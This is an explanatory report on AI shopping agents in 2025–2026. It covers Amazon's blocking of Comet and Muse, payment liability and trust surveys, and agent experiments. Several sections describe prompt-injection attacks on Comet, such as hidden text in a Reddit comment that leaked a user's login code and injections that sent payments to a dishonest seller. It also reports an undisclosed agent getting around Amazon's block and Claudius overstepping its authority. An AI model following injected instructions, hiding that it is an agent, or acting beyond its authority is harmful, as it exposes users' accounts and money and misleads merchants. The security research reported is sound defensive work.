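Amazon acted against the next agent before there was a final ruling. Meta announced Muse, a personal agent that can complete purchases, on September 8, 2026. Amazon asked Meta to leave its store out of the product, and Meta declined. By September 20, Amazon was blocking Muse. When the agent tried to shop there, a pop-up appeared with a notice that it was not authorized.

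TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports Amazon's complaint that Muse captured customers' login details and shopped without disclosing that it was an agent or which company operated it. Amazon treated both as security and privacy risks, and repeated its statement about Comet almost word for word.

When Meta launched Muse, it said that the agent could not directly see a user's passwords or payment methods, because a separate secure system stored them. TechSpot considers this partly at odds with Amazon's account, but both could be true. The AI model may never see a password even though one of Meta's computers holds it. Amazon could reasonably worry about Meta holding passwords, because a break-in there might expose Amazon accounts. Meta's assurance also doesn't address the complaint about identity, which is unrelated to password security.

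Unlike Comet, Muse opens Amazon's website from Meta's computers rather than the customer's, a difference that could matter in court. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, and PPC Land notes that the same machine stores the user's credentials. Cooley had warned in August that agents built this way would carry more legal risk.

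Meta would still have an argument based on the *Cablevision* case, which Goldman mentions. It concerned a service that recorded television programmes remotely for its customers, and the court held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. That was a copyright case, but a judge could apply the same idea to a shopper who tells Muse to buy a kettle.

TechSpot reports that Amazon was also working to keep out agents from Google and OpenAI. As the holiday season approached, Marketplace still counted Amazon among the sites that blocked shopping agents.

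### Amazon's own agent on other shops' sites

While Amazon was keeping other companies' agents out, its own agent was buying from shops that had not asked to take part. Buy for Me, the feature in Amazon's app that places orders on other brands' websites, began with 65,000 products and grew to more than half a million. To offer these products, Amazon had to show customers listings based on the other shops' product information.

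Perplexity claimed in its appeal brief that Amazon often did this without the retailers' knowledge or permission, and that Amazon had even listed Perplexity's own merchandise. It argued that Amazon therefore should not be able to ask a court to stop Perplexity from doing something similar. The Ninth Circuit decided the case on other grounds.

Perplexity stood to gain from making Amazon look hypocritical, but merchants had also complained about Amazon. In January 2026, owners of small shops told CNBC that Amazon had listed their goods without asking. Some found out only when orders began arriving through Amazon's system, and some received orders for products they did not have in stock. Amazon said that it was testing the programme, that the programme helped shops reach new customers, and that any business could opt out by email.

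The stock problem is a failure of an AI shopping product, though it seems to have come from the listing, before the agent reached the checkout. A small shop then has to cancel the order and disappoint a customer who may never have visited its website.

Amazon demanded that Perplexity ask permission first, but its own Buy for Me programme included merchants unless they opted out. Merchants who had never heard of the programme couldn't opt out, although Amazon could say that it followed its own principle by respecting the decisions of those who did. Amazon's security objections apply less to Buy for Me, which used checkouts open to anyone, than to Perplexity's Comet, which entered password-protected accounts. Its argument that a shop should be able to decide how its products reach customers applies equally to both.

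### Protecting customers or protecting income

Of Amazon's reasons for shutting out agents, the claim that they make poor purchases had the least evidence behind it. Amazon's letter to Perplexity described what might go wrong, and Perplexity argued in its brief that Amazon had produced no evidence of a customer complaining about Comet or having a problem with it. Amazon may have lacked evidence partly because it could not easily tell Comet's orders from anyone else's, which is why it demanded identification. Still, if bad orders were common, one might expect Amazon to have found some after months of investigation.

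The security concern has better support. Between August and October 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, and at the security firm LayerX published several serious weaknesses in Comet. Some allowed prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page for the agent to follow. An agent logged in to a shopping account is a tempting target. The research showed that theft was possible, so shops had a legitimate reason to be careful, but it did not show that anyone stole from an Amazon customer in this way.

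Amazon's engineers also spent time separating Comet's traffic from that of ordinary customers, and did more work when Perplexity got around the barrier. Amazon put its damages at well over $260,000. Much of this was the cost of finding and blocking an agent that did not identify itself, so the figure is a poor guide to what a declared agent would have cost to serve.

Amazon earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, and EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* forecasts $83.34 billion for 2026. Most of the money comes from sponsored products in search results. A brand might pay to have its kettle appear above the others so that shoppers notice it. If Comet reads the results instead, it may go straight to the kettle that fits the request. The brand would then have paid for an ad no shopper saw, or Amazon couldn't charge for it.

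Amazon's complaint supports part of this explanation. Amazon wrote that advertisers pay to reach humans and that it had to filter out ads loaded by agents before billing advertisers. It described the filtering as an expense and disputed that it was acting to protect its ad sales, but by its own account, agents interfered with its advertising business. The amount of income at stake is unknown because neither company has published how many purchases Comet made.

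Advertising can't be the whole explanation, though, because Walmart also has a large and fast-growing advertising business and was more welcoming to agents. Daniel Danker said that Walmart would "not block things on a speculative or hypothetical concern". Walmart may have been more open because it sells less online than Amazon and had more to gain from shoppers who would otherwise have gone to Amazon. EMARKETER similarly suggests that smaller shops may welcome agents if the agents bring in sales.

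Customer data is a weaker motive for restricting Comet than it first appears, because customers bought through their own Amazon accounts and Amazon still learned what they bought and where it was shipped. However, its record of what customers viewed and rejected was mixed with the agent's choices, which could make its recommendations worse. Amazon would have lost far more information if the agent had ordered through its maker's account, as Buy with Pro did.

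Amazon also had its own shopping assistant, Rufus, which more than 300 million people used in 2025. Amazon credited it with nearly $12 billion in additional annual sales. Rufus can track a product's price and buy the product automatically when the price falls, so Amazon was clearly not opposed to software placing orders. In March 2026, Amazon also began charging advertisers for clicks on sponsored prompts in its AI shopping conversations. Comet and Muse would have competed with Rufus for the same customers on Amazon's site. Amazon therefore had a strong commercial interest in excluding them, although its security concerns may still have been honest.

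Retailers could have any of these motives even if the agents worked well. A barrier like the one Amazon built in August 2025 blocks an agent for being an agent, before anyone can see whether it would have picked the right product. Perplexity's Comet got around that barrier within a day, but this doesn't show that its agent shopped well. When a pop-up stops an order, the shopper will still see an agent that couldn't do the job.

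## Fraud, liability and consumer trust, August 2025 to November 2026

The security weakness behind Amazon's objection to Comet affects any agent that reads text written by strangers and can spend its user's money.

### Why hidden instructions matter more when an agent can pay

A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and it can't always tell which parts are instructions. Prompt injection exploits this. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to summarise reviews of a kettle, and one review contains a hidden command. The likely harm is a bad summary if the chatbot can only write text, but could be an unwanted order or a stolen password if it also has a saved card and a logged-in shopping account.

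Shopping agents read a lot of text from strangers, such as sellers' descriptions and customer reviews. Browsers normally prevent one website from reading another's data. Chaikin and Sahib point out in *Agentic Browser Security*, a 2025 report from the browser maker Brave, that this protection is of little use when an assistant has the user's access to every open account. A comment on a discussion forum could then affect what happens in the user's email or bank account.

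*Scamlexity*, a report by the security company Guardio, warns that a trick that works on one AI model can work against everyone who uses that model. People fall for scams too, but one person's mistake does not make the next person more likely to repeat it.

In-chat checkout is less exposed. With Instant Checkout, ChatGPT didn't have to read the shop's payment pages, and each payment token worked for only one shop and one amount. Sellers still supplied the product descriptions and could use them to try to steer the recommendations.

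### The fake Walmart

To test Comet in 2025, Guardio created a fake Walmart store with a single prompt to a website-building tool and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch there. In the run that Guardio describes most fully, Comet found the watch, added it to the cart and filled in the address and card details saved in the browser, all without asking for confirmation. It ignored several signs that the site did not belong to Walmart.

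Guardio repeated the test "multiple times" but does not report how many runs it did or how many ended in each result. Comet sometimes refused to buy and sometimes asked the user to complete the checkout by hand. The test therefore shows that Comet could pay a fake shop, but it does not measure how often this would happen.

Guardio assumed that an advertisement, a spam email or a manipulated search result had already brought the shopper to the fake store, so Comet did not choose it over the real Walmart. Comet failed to detect a fraud that had already fooled its user, as did Google Safe Browsing, the browser's built-in warning system. A person completing the purchase by hand would have had a few more chances to become suspicious.

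The fake shop contained no hidden instructions. Guardio tested prompt injection separately, using a fake CAPTCHA page with hidden text that caused Comet to download a harmless file. In a third scenario, Comet opened a link in a fake bank email and helped the user fill in a fraudulent login page. NJIT's *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam* describes a later test in which Guardio tricked Comet in under four minutes.

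Brave's evidence against Comet was a single demonstration, in which the assistant did not buy anything. The researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet then revealed the user's email address and a one-time login code, which would have let an attacker take over the user's Perplexity account.

Neither Guardio nor Brave demonstrated a hidden instruction that caused Comet to make a purchase. Guardio got Comet to pay a scammer without using prompt injection, while Brave got it to follow a stranger's hidden instructions, which did not involve a payment. An attacker could plausibly combine the two methods.

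### What Perplexity changed

Brave reported the weakness to Perplexity on July 25, 2025. Perplexity introduced a fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete the following day. On August 13, the problem appeared to be solved, and Brave published its findings a week later. Further tests showed that Perplexity still had not fully prevented this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again. Guardio mentions no change by Perplexity in response to the fake shop.

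Guardio's result is also hard to reconcile with Perplexity's later statement in court that Comet needed the user's further authorization to buy anything. Perplexity may have changed the product in the meantime, or the requirement may have depended on the model asking for authorization, as it did with OpenAI's Operator.

Chaikin and Sahib recommended that browsers separate the user's instructions from page content, check each proposed action against the user's request, and keep agent functions apart from ordinary browsing. They also recommended that the user confirm sensitive actions just before they happen. Confirmation can prevent harm even after an attacker has fooled the model, as long as the browser enforces it so that the model can't skip it. It helps less against a convincing fake shop, because the user may approve the purchase.

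*Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a later post on Sahib's website, describes the problem as industry-wide and says OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its ChatGPT Atlas browser. Brave was developing a competing assistant and Guardio sells protection against scams, so both stood to gain from alarming results. But Perplexity acknowledged the weakness Brave reported, which makes that finding hard to dismiss.

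Both companies tested 2025 versions of one product and published no failure rates. Their results justified caution when retailers and banks were deciding how to treat the first agents, but a shopper can't use those results to estimate how likely an agent sold in late 2026 is to fall for the same tricks.

### When someone else uses the card

If a fake shop's operators used the card details they received from Comet to buy something elsewhere, that would be ordinary card fraud. Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50. Debit card holders can be liable for more if they report a loss late.

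The user would probably have to dispute the payment for the nonexistent watch on the ground that the goods never arrived, because the user did ask for a watch. The bank would then try to recover the money from the fake shop's payment processor, and whoever ran the shop might have disappeared with it.

Operator's egg order fits neither description neatly. Geoffrey Fowler had not authorised it in the everyday sense, but Regulation Z defines unauthorised use more narrowly, as use by another person who has no actual, implied or apparent authority and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. Fowler had logged Operator in to an account with a stored card, and he received the eggs. Because an AI agent is not a person, it is also debatable whether the definition applies at all.

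### When the agent orders the wrong thing

When an order is authorised but mistaken, as with the black kettle, the buyer wanted to buy something, but not what the agent bought. The buyer's complaint is against the agent's maker, but the terms of service give the buyer little help.

Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* make the buyer, not Stripe, responsible for purchases made through its consumer services. ConductAtlas, a firm that monitors terms of service, reports in *Limitation of Liability* that OpenAI's terms exclude indirect losses and cap its liability at $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is more. If a court enforced the cap, a free user could recover at most $100, and someone paying $200 a month could recover up to $2,400.

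The cap hardly matters for a $31 kettle, where the larger obstacles are the effort of making a claim and the need to show that the agent, not a vague request, caused the mistake. It would matter more for a sofa or a set of flights. A cheap order could also lead to large losses, for example if a missing part delays a building job, but the terms exclude indirect losses altogether.

These disputes are simplest when the merchant misdescribed the product. If a shop lists a black kettle as white, the shop is responsible whether a person or an agent bought it. Stripe's terms make the merchant responsible for quality, accuracy, returns and, in most cases, refunds. Responsibility is less clear when the shop's listing was correct but the chatbot changed its meaning, as with the Etsy jewellery that AI described as vintage because it contained vintage parts.

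ConductAtlas reviewed the terms of six companies, including Visa, OpenAI, Stripe and PayPal, and concluded that the companies handle disputes over agents' purchases under rules written for human buyers. Those rules do not clearly divide liability for an unwanted purchase among the AI company, the payment network and the card issuer. eMarketer's *OpenAI’s agentic commerce ambitions get a reality check* lists disputes and chargebacks among the matters for which AI shopping platforms need clear procedures.

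### What a signed mandate can prove

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to provide better evidence in these disputes. It uses mandates, which are cryptographically signed digital records. The signature lets others check who signed a record and whether it has been changed since.

An intent mandate records what the buyer wants the agent to do, for example to buy a white electric kettle that costs no more than $40 and arrives by Friday. The agent can then act within those conditions while the buyer is away. A cart mandate records the exact product and price of a particular purchase. AP2 also requires the merchant to sign the checkout it offers, so the merchant can't later deny having quoted that price.

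If a buyer signed an intent mandate for a white kettle and the agent ordered a black one, the mandate and the cart would show that the agent had departed from its instructions. The shop could also show that it had supplied what was in the cart. This evidence would help both the buyer and the shop in a dispute with the agent's maker. But if the buyer had also signed a cart that listed the black kettle, even without reading it, the evidence would favour the agent's maker.

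De Valois-Franklin and colleagues argue that such protocols provide strong evidence of the facts they sign, but do not show that the signed cart matched the buyer's request. A short intent mandate may omit requirements the buyer never thought to mention, such as a kettle that fits under a low shelf. A mandate also can't show whether the seller's description was honest or whether hidden text on a page influenced the agent's choice.

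The same researchers describe an agent that tries to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The resort's page lists a nightly rate that includes a mandatory charge but does not mention tax. If the agent books and the final bill exceeds the budget, the agent's own record is the only record of the terms displayed when it decided to book. A checkout signed by the merchant would provide better evidence, but only at merchants that have adopted the protocol.

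### The card networks' rules

Visa's requirements for agent companies, which include registration and spending controls, address the related problem banks face in telling whether an unusual purchase came from the cardholder, a permitted agent or a thief. Forestell (2026), Visa's chief product and strategy officer, writes in *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?* that merchants' fraud systems often flag a legitimate agent as a threat because it resembles an attacker.

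Visa and Mastercard offer ways to identify agents and issue them special payment tokens in place of card numbers. Forestell reports that Amazon's Buy for Me already used Visa's system and that more than 150 card issuers were testing agent payments. According to Forrester's timeline of agent payments, both networks began working with FIS, a banking technology supplier, in January 2026 to help banks recognise purchases that agents start.

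A token tied to one shop would have reduced the potential damage in Guardio's test, where Comet handed over card details that a thief could use elsewhere. Identifying agents also gives a bank someone to contact when one misbehaves. Neither measure helps an agent understand what its user wants, so a registered agent with a valid token can still buy the wrong product.

### What people said about trust

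*Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, Fortune, November 27, 2026) reports that 54% of American adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted generative AI to handle transactions for them. The obvious reading is that people are happy to browse with AI but afraid to let it pay.

The 23% matches a figure from a Harris Poll that Visa (2026) released in September, based on interviews from May. The 54% is harder to interpret. Wahba mentions an October Morning Consult poll for Visa, and Money Talks News' *Is AI This Holiday Shopping Season’s Secret Santa?* (2026) also reports 54% from Visa's holiday survey, but as the share who were comfortable with letting AI suggest gift ideas, not the share who had used it. Two questions may have produced the same percentage, or someone may have mislabelled one result. Either way, the gap between 54% and 23%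 does not measure how many AI shoppers refuse to let AI pay.

The answers also depended heavily on which company the question named. In the Harris Poll, 61% said they would trust Visa to handle agentic transactions. Forestell presents this as trust rising from 23% to 61% when Visa secures the purchase, but people may have been expressing confidence in a familiar card brand. In a survey Visa commissioned a few months earlier, only 35% trusted AI backed by a payment network.

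Chain Store Age reports that six in ten respondents to the same earlier survey would not let AI spend any amount without approval.

| Survey | Who answered and when | What they answered, as reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris Poll for Visa | 2,065 US consumers, May 26–28, 2026 | Trust generative AI to handle payment transactions on their behalf | 23% |
| Harris Poll for Visa | About 1,030 of the same consumers for each brand | Would trust Visa to handle agentic transactions | 61% |
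| Visa's earlier survey | 2,000 US adults, January 29–February 6, 2026 | Trust AI enabled by a payment network | 35% |
| Visa's earlier survey | Same | Trust independent AI agents | 28% |
| Visa's holiday survey | More than 1,000 US adults, reported October 2026 | Comfortable with AI suggesting gift ideas | 54% |
| Kantar, cited by eMarketer | Shoppers, May, apparently 2025 | Completely trust AI to buy on their behalf | 30% |

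Visa commissioned most of these surveys and sells the security it presents as the remedy for low trust. But because Visa promotes agent payments, it would have little reason to invent a figure as low as 23%. The 61% deserves more caution because it also serves as advertising for Visa. Kantar's 30% is a strict measure because of the word "completely", and many people who use online banking might not say they completely trust it.

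### Theft, judgement and the wish to choose

People who answer "no" when asked whether they trust AI with payments may fear that someone will steal their card details, expect the agent to buy the wrong product, or see no point in handing over a task they find easy or enjoy. Better security would help only with the fear of theft, and a better model would mainly help with doubts about the agent's judgement.

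The strongest survey evidence on theft comes from Visa's *74% of Asia Pacific Consumers Already Use AI to Shop*, for which YouGov questioned 14,764 consumers in 14 Asia-Pacific markets in September 2025. In some markets, better payment security was the change most likely to increase adoption. Visa again had an interest in that finding, and it may not apply to American shoppers.

Consumers in several American surveys doubted AI's judgement. NewsRadio 1360 KKTX's *More Consumers Considering Using AI For Holiday Shopping* (2026) cites a YouGov report in which 56% of respondents worried about outdated information. Shoppers had some reason for doubt. In a benchmark that Visa (2026) published in November, AI models passed only 57.2% of attempts at simulated shopping tasks, although the best model passed 82.2%.

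Sataua (2026), in *Tech companies want AI to shop for you*, reports a Bank of America survey in which 72% of Americans did not plan to use AI for holiday shopping, up from 49% in 2025. Of those people, 42% gave personal or ethical reasons, 37% said AI took away the personal side of giving and 26% did not trust its recommendations. More accurate recommendations would do little for people who want to choose gifts themselves. Colleen Kirk, a marketing professor, told Sataua that the effort of choosing a gift makes people feel it is their own.

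Few people feel the same way about dishwasher tablets as about gifts, and Kirk thought AI better suited to groceries, household supplies and price comparisons. But reordering the tablets from a shop's app is already quick, which leaves people little reason to use an agent. None of these surveys asked directly whether people already found shopping easy enough, and some who answered "no" to a question about trust may have had that reason.

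Instant Checkout sold little, even though it had the approval step that six in ten Americans wanted and didn't give the shop the buyer's card number. A well-informed buyer had less to fear from it than from a browser agent. Some buyers may not have known about these protections, but fear of an AI spending money on its own can't be the main reason people avoided Instant Checkout, because it couldn't buy anything without their approval.

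### What people did

Forrester found that American consumers' use of Instant Checkout was low and "stagnant from debut to discontinuation". It published no percentage, sample size or question wording with this finding. The result agrees with Etsy's report of low sales and Walmart's conversion figure. But few shops ever joined, so use could have stayed flat even if the shoppers who saw a "Buy" button liked it.

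Retail Brew's *Why agentic shopping adoption remains low despite the hype* cites data from the logistics company Radial showing that 58% of consumers were open to ordering through an AI assistant, but only 6% had tried it. This gap is hard to interpret. Some of the 58% would probably never order this way, and others may not have had the chance at a shop they use. Radial is also not a neutral source, since it ships orders for online retailers.

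Bank of America asked its AI question in the same way in both years, so the rise from 49% to 72% probably reflects a real change in what people intended. Lora Monfared, its head of consumer credit cards, suggested that curiosity had worn off. But the bank had no data on whether its customers were using AI less, and people short of ideas in late December may change their minds.

Companies that process or receive the orders reported little buying by agents in late 2026. PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven't* (2026) quotes Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, as seeing adoption for shopping. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that agent payments were still limited as of Visa's October earnings call, with more promise in purchases between businesses. Target's chief executive told analysts in November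 that agentic shopping accounted for only a small amount of sales, according to Wahba, who also cites the consultancy Bain's finding that AI assistants supplied less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. The statements from Visa and Target carry some weight because both companies were investing in the technology.

China is a large counterexample. Alipay announced in February 2026 that its AI payment service had processed 120 million transactions. Forrester reports that most came from Qwen, a chatbot made by Alibaba, whose users mainly bought food and drinks from Alibaba's own delivery service. Alibaba therefore did not have to persuade large numbers of independent shops to connect, and a wrong order of food or drink costs little. The figure does not measure customer satisfaction, but it shows that very large numbers of people will buy through a chatbot when the purchase is small and routine.

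## How agents chose and spent in experiments, June 2025 to 2026

A completed order can still be a bad purchase, as Operator's egg order showed. An agent makes an error of completion when it fails to place an order. It makes an error of choice when it places one that breaks the buyer's instructions or is worse than another it could have placed.

An agent's bad choices are hard to identify because sensible people may prefer different products. Some researchers have measured profit or given simulated buyers a known value for each order. Others have changed a detail that should not matter, such as a product's position on the page, and checked whether the agent's choice changed.

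### A shop run by Claude

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, describes the experiment. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers on the messaging service Slack. It could search the web and sell almost anything, but its emails reached only Andon Labs, whose staff acted as the wholesaler and restocked the shop.

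The shop lost money. An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when it bought a large batch of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

Claudius also missed easy profits. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. Employees talked it into giving discounts and free goods. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it announced an end to discount codes but brought them back within days.

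Anthropic then changed several things at once. *Project Vend* (2025), its second report, published in December, covers a period when Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic let Claudius see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and compare suppliers in a web browser, and made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic, and weeks with losses largely disappeared.

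Another addition, a supervising agent called Seymour Cash, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

Some of the remaining mistakes could have had legal consequences. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. Claudius offered a person who had reported shoplifting a job as a guard, though it had no authority to do so, and the pay of $10 an hour was below California's minimum wage. It also accepted an employee's unsupported claim about a vote and announced that a colleague was the new chief executive.

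The improvement between the phases can't be credited to the newer models alone, because the tools and instructions changed too and the staff had begun to tire of haggling. Anthropic still did not let Claudius pay suppliers by itself, so a person had to check each purchase.

### Agents that haggled for their owners

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used agents as both buyers and sellers. In December 2025, 69 employees received $100 each and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell in interviews that lasted under ten minutes. Their agents then listed the goods, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting the employees. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents agreed on 186 sales worth just over $4,000.

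Anthropic ran three more versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest at the time. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

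The participants barely noticed the difference, rating the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant balanced. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked Opus's results higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher, without knowing which model was which. That split could easily be chance.

This weakens one of Perplexity's arguments against Amazon, that Amazon had produced no evidence of customers complaining about Comet. A customer who pays a few dollars too much may never find out, so the absence of complaints is better evidence about errors a buyer can see, such as receiving a black kettle after ordering another color.

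One employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. The choice suited his taste, but the agent had no information about his possessions. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no measurable difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of sellers who gave that instruction. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, however, and weak agents might have got worse deals from companies trying to profit from them.

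### How position and labels changed the choice

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues used a simulated shop called ACES to study how AI models choose between products. They showed the models a page of eight products and asked them to pick one. They shuffled the products' positions, varied prices, ratings and review counts, and added labels at random. Because the labels were random, labelled products were no better on average than unlabelled ones, so any difference in how often the models chose them came from the labels.

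The researchers then fitted a conditional logit, a standard model of choice. It gives each product a score that adds up the effects of its position, labels, price, rating, reviews and general appeal. If product *i* has score *Uᵢ*, the agent chooses it with probability

P(*i*) = exp(*Uᵢ*) / Σ exp(*Uⱼ*),

where the sum covers all eight products. For GPT-4.1, an "Overall Pick" label, the shop's own recommendation, added 0.802 to the score. This multiplies the odds of a choice by exp(0.802), or about 2.2, and raises a product's chance from 10% to 19.9%.

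| Change to a product the agent chose 10% of the time | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price higher by 10% (calculated from the published coefficients) | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

The models preferred cheaper, better-rated products, as a careful shopper would, but an "Overall Pick" label could outweigh a large difference in price. By the same estimates, GPT-4.1 would choose a kettle with the label at about $51 as often as the same kettle without it at $31. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the price with the label could rise to about $74. These figures assume that the formula holds for such large price changes. Outside an experiment, a shop's recommendation may also carry real information.

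A product's position on the page also strongly affected agents' choices. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Moving from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of the price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but only a 17% increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A seller could therefore lose the advantage of its position when a shopper switched models, even if the page stayed the same.

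Allouah and colleagues found similar biases when they replaced the page with a plain text list, so a product feed of the kind merchants sent OpenAI would not remove them. Telling the agent to ignore position did little to reduce position bias. Also telling it to prioritise price made it more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, though some position bias remained.

Sellers could exploit these habits. The researchers had an AI model rewrite one product's description, without inventing features, and repeated 200 trials. The change had no statistically significant effect in three-quarters of the combinations of product and buying model. In the rest, the gains were large, including 23.6 percentage points for an iPhone cover with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the buyer. The cover had not changed, but a better description can help a buyer find a suitable product, so these gains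 are not all errors.

The experiment had no human control group. Human shoppers also favour products near the top and respond to badges, and Allouah and colleagues note that the models' sensitivity to price was broadly similar to published estimates for people. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* did include a human baseline and, according to the MIT Media Lab, tested 17 models in more than 80,000 shopping experiments. Its abstract describes the agents as "strongly biased choosers".

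### Accepting the first offer

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which agents acted for both buyers and sellers. It had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searched for businesses, asked their agents about prices and amenities, received offers and paid for one.

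Each customer wanted particular items and amenities, and an order that missed any of them counted as worth nothing. The researchers valued a correct order at twice the average price of its items, then subtracted what the customer paid. If a meal cost $11 on average, a correct $10 order left the customer $12 better off. A completed $9 order from a restaurant without the live music the customer wanted left them $9 worse off.

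Agents did well when the researchers gave them the three best-matching businesses, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. But when the number of search results rose from three to 100 in the restaurant market, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its drop may be larger than it would be in normal use.

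Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see, and then tended to accept the first offer. They chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it in every run in at least one market. GPT-4.1 favored the first offer least, choosing the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third contractor's 13.3%. That 4.5-fold advantage is well below the 10- to 30-fold advantage that the paper's summary attributes to fast responders.

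Accepting the first offer does no harm if later offers are no better. But with 100 search results, early offers are more likely to come from businesses that don't fit the request, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the losses. In a real market, agents that accept the first offer would reward shops for answering quickly rather than for charging less.

The order of the search results mattered much less. When GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among three identical businesses, each model picked the three about equally often. ACES had found a strong position effect for GPT-4.1, but the two tests used different layouts and numbers of options, so position bias seems to depend on the set-up as well as the model.

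Some businesses also lied in their descriptions by claiming awards they had not won, inventing happy customers or spreading rumours about competitors, and some used prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the tricks. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business. Sonnet 4.5 still took the first offer, so a model that resists lies does not necessarily compare prices.

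### Misleading pages, agents and people

Real shops have long used page designs that push visitors into spending or sharing more than they intended. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested how well agents and people avoid these "dark patterns". They built 600 tasks on artificial websites and took another 100 from saved copies of real ones. In one example, a shopper asks for a bouquet and the site adds a vase to the order. An agent that buys both has completed the purchase but fallen for the dark pattern.

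| Share of attempts in which the design worked | GPT-5 | o3 with Browser Use | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| All artificial sites | 70.8% | 59.6% | 31.0% |
| Copies of real sites | 69.9% | 55.0% | 33.4% |
| Hidden costs or items added without asking (artificial sites) | 62.5% | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Claims that a product is popular (artificial sites) | 88.6% | 60.0% | 17.7% |
| Obstacles to the choice the user wants (artificial sites) | 95.9% | 85.7% | 44.0% |

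When the researchers removed the dark patterns from the artificial sites, agents completed almost every task, so these patterns caused the failures. The gap between agents and people was largest for claims about popularity. People were not much better than agents at spotting hidden extras and did slightly worse than o3.

The artificial sites may have been somewhat unfair to agents, because the researchers let an agent try each design and then made it harder. The gap was about as large on real sites, which eases this concern. Cuvin and colleagues also concluded that larger models and more reasoning made agents easier to steer. In their main results, however, GPT-5 fell for fewer of the artificial designs than the older GPT-4o, so a newer model is not necessarily easier to steer.

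The human figure is less certain than it looks. *SusBench* (2025), another comparison of agents and people, warns that its participants were young, well-educated, experienced shoppers who knew they were in a laboratory. Less experienced shoppers might do worse, and people spending their own money at home might be more or less careful.

### Which results hold for 2026 models

The best evidence on a 2026 model comes from Alhamoud's *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly*, which tests 19 influence techniques found in online product comparisons, across ten types of product. The techniques affected the rankings of all seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The test measured recommendations, not purchases, but an agent that ranks the wrong product first may well buy it.

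A poster for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* adds Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, all from late 2025, to the ACES experiments. It reports that a product's position still affected agents' choices, and that the effect differed between models. The researchers also found that newer agents made fewer mistakes when one product was clearly the best, but that a model update could abruptly shift sales from one product to another.

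Other 2026 studies suggest that position effects persist but are often modest. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models recommended a hotel in fifth place 3.7 percentage points less often than one in first place. Most models were nearly neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash, by then an old model, favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that agents chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. The models tested included GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so even recent studies do not always use recent models.

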